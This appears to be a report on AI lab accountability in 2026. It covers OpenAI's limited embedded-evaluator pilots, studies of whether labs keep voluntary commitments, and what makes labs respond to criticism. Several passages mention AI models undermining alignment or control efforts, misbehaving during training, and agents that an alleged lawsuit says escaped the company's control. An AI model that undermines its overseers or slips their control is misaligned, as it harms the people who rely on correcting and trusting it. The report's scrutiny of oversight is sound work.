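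### What happened to OpenAI's promise of access

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he made the promise after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the field and Anthropic said it would set up such a programme.

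Within a week, outsiders tried to set terms for evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic in a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). Four days later, OpenAI published its own terms, which listed four areas to assess and seven principles for assessors, one of which gave the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

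On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed arrangement, in which six people will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal this. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

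The terms allow much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it could also stop Apollo from reporting a warning supported only by what employees tell it.

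OpenAI answered that no standards exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. One clear strength of the agreement with Apollo is that OpenAI may not remove information merely because a finding is unfavourable. It may remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions and when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

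By December 4, the evaluators themselves were saying the promise had not been met. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apollo considered the terms inadequate for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce also said it did not have employee-like access.

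Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI had presented the pilots as fulfilling different commitments, under what Mowshowitz called the White House Accord, and had not mentioned Altman's pledge. For now, it seems fair to say that OpenAI has let evaluators in for limited periods and purposes. It has said it expects to do more, but Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are not continuing access.

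### How well labs keep promises in general

Altman's lapse on his pledge would be more worrying if it were part of a pattern. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline. Sixteen companies had signed eight commitments, including outside testing, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. The paper divides these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

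The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence from the company, not that it broke its promise. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and they have good reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights from theft. Some signatories mostly didn't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed a company's behaviour. The scores measure how far the public can confirm compliance, and even the best-known companies' compliance can be confirmed only in part.

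Testing the product gives more direct evidence about some promises. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, posed as child users to test OpenAI's claims about protecting children. Newsroom America carried the group's announcement, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which says that 41% of the answers were harmful, and that 82% were harmful when testers used simple tricks. ChatGPT also almost never notified parents when a simulated child was in crisis. The percentages depend on which questions the group chose, so they don't show how often real children get harmful answers. But notifying parents is a specific feature that OpenAI had promised, and OpenAI could check this result by rerunning the same conversations.

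Vague promises cause more trouble than broken ones because nobody can establish what would break them. Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments state what evidence would show compliance, and suggested a public report six months later. Altman never defined "employee-like". Vague wording also caused the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over OpenAI's safety framework. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that OpenAI said it had meant the disputed safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and admitted it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear and contained no such condition. No independent body could settle the disagreement before the model's release.

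### What makes a lab respond

When a lab changes course, people usually credit one of five things: a precise finding that anyone can repeat, access to the lab, press attention, what rival labs do, or legal force. The table compares these explanations with six well-documented cases.

| Case | Precise finding | Access from the lab | Heavy press | Rivals already did it | Legal pressure | What the company did |
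|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis audit | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Cut errors sharply |
| Grok 4's missing card | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the EU | Published a card, gave no reason |
| METR's review of gpt-oss | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Adopted about half the recommendations |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Made it visible within two days |
| Meta's tests without tools | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Noted the flaw, kept the method |
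| OpenAI's promise of access | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lawsuit came later | Started limited pilots |

Six cases can't establish a general rule, especially since most are well known because the company acted. They are more useful for ruling out simple explanations.

A precise finding helps because the company can see what to fix and everyone can see whether it has done so. Of the cases here, the face-analysis study has the best evidence that criticism worked. But Meta received a precise criticism of its hacking tests and used the same method again. Most of the 179 Belfer findings also still have no documented response, even though all were empirical results about identifiable models.

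Access also seems to help. METR could tell OpenAI which experiments to change while there was still time, and companies that discussed their drafts with the Transparency Index released a good deal of new information. But a lab that invites an evaluator is already somewhat willing to listen, so invited evaluators would probably see more change even if access itself had no effect. Their agreements also make responses easier to count, because METR listed what OpenAI had adopted, whereas an outside critic may never hear about a fix. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that companies control the terms whether they merely agree to an evaluation or pay for it. A lab can therefore respond readily to the questions it has allowed while keeping harder ones out of scope.

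The evidence that press attention changes what labs do is mostly anecdotal, though some of the anecdotes are striking. Anthropic reversed its policy on Fable 5's hidden safeguard, and OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, soon after public criticism. In both cases, the company could fix the problem by changing a policy. Press attention seems less effective when the remedy is slow or expensive. Altman promised access in a single post, but two months later, when fewer people were watching, OpenAI offered much less. Fortune's report of the Midas Project's accusation also didn't settle that dispute.

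What rival labs do probably matters, since Altman's pledge followed Anthropic's and Marks could judge xAI by what other labs already did. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores. This could be because members copy one another, but they are also among the biggest companies and have the most staff to write such documents. Labs can also copy each other's worse practices, as some may have done when they weakened their pledges to pause.

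Legal force has the clearest mechanism but the shortest record so far. The Future of Life Institute observed in its summer 2026 index that labs including xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This suggests that laws make labs publish more, which is mainly what those laws require. It is still unknown whether legal action makes labs fix the problems critics find. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16 over 80 incidents in which it allegedly lost control of its AI agents, including the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced its pilots the same day, but Transluce had dated its own announcement November 13, so the lawsuit can't have produced that agreement. The Center for Countering Digital Harm says its earlier research is helping Oregon's case against OpenAI and that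 Virginia is using its work against Elon Musk's companies. A court's reliance on that research would be a much better test of the explanation than the group's own claims.
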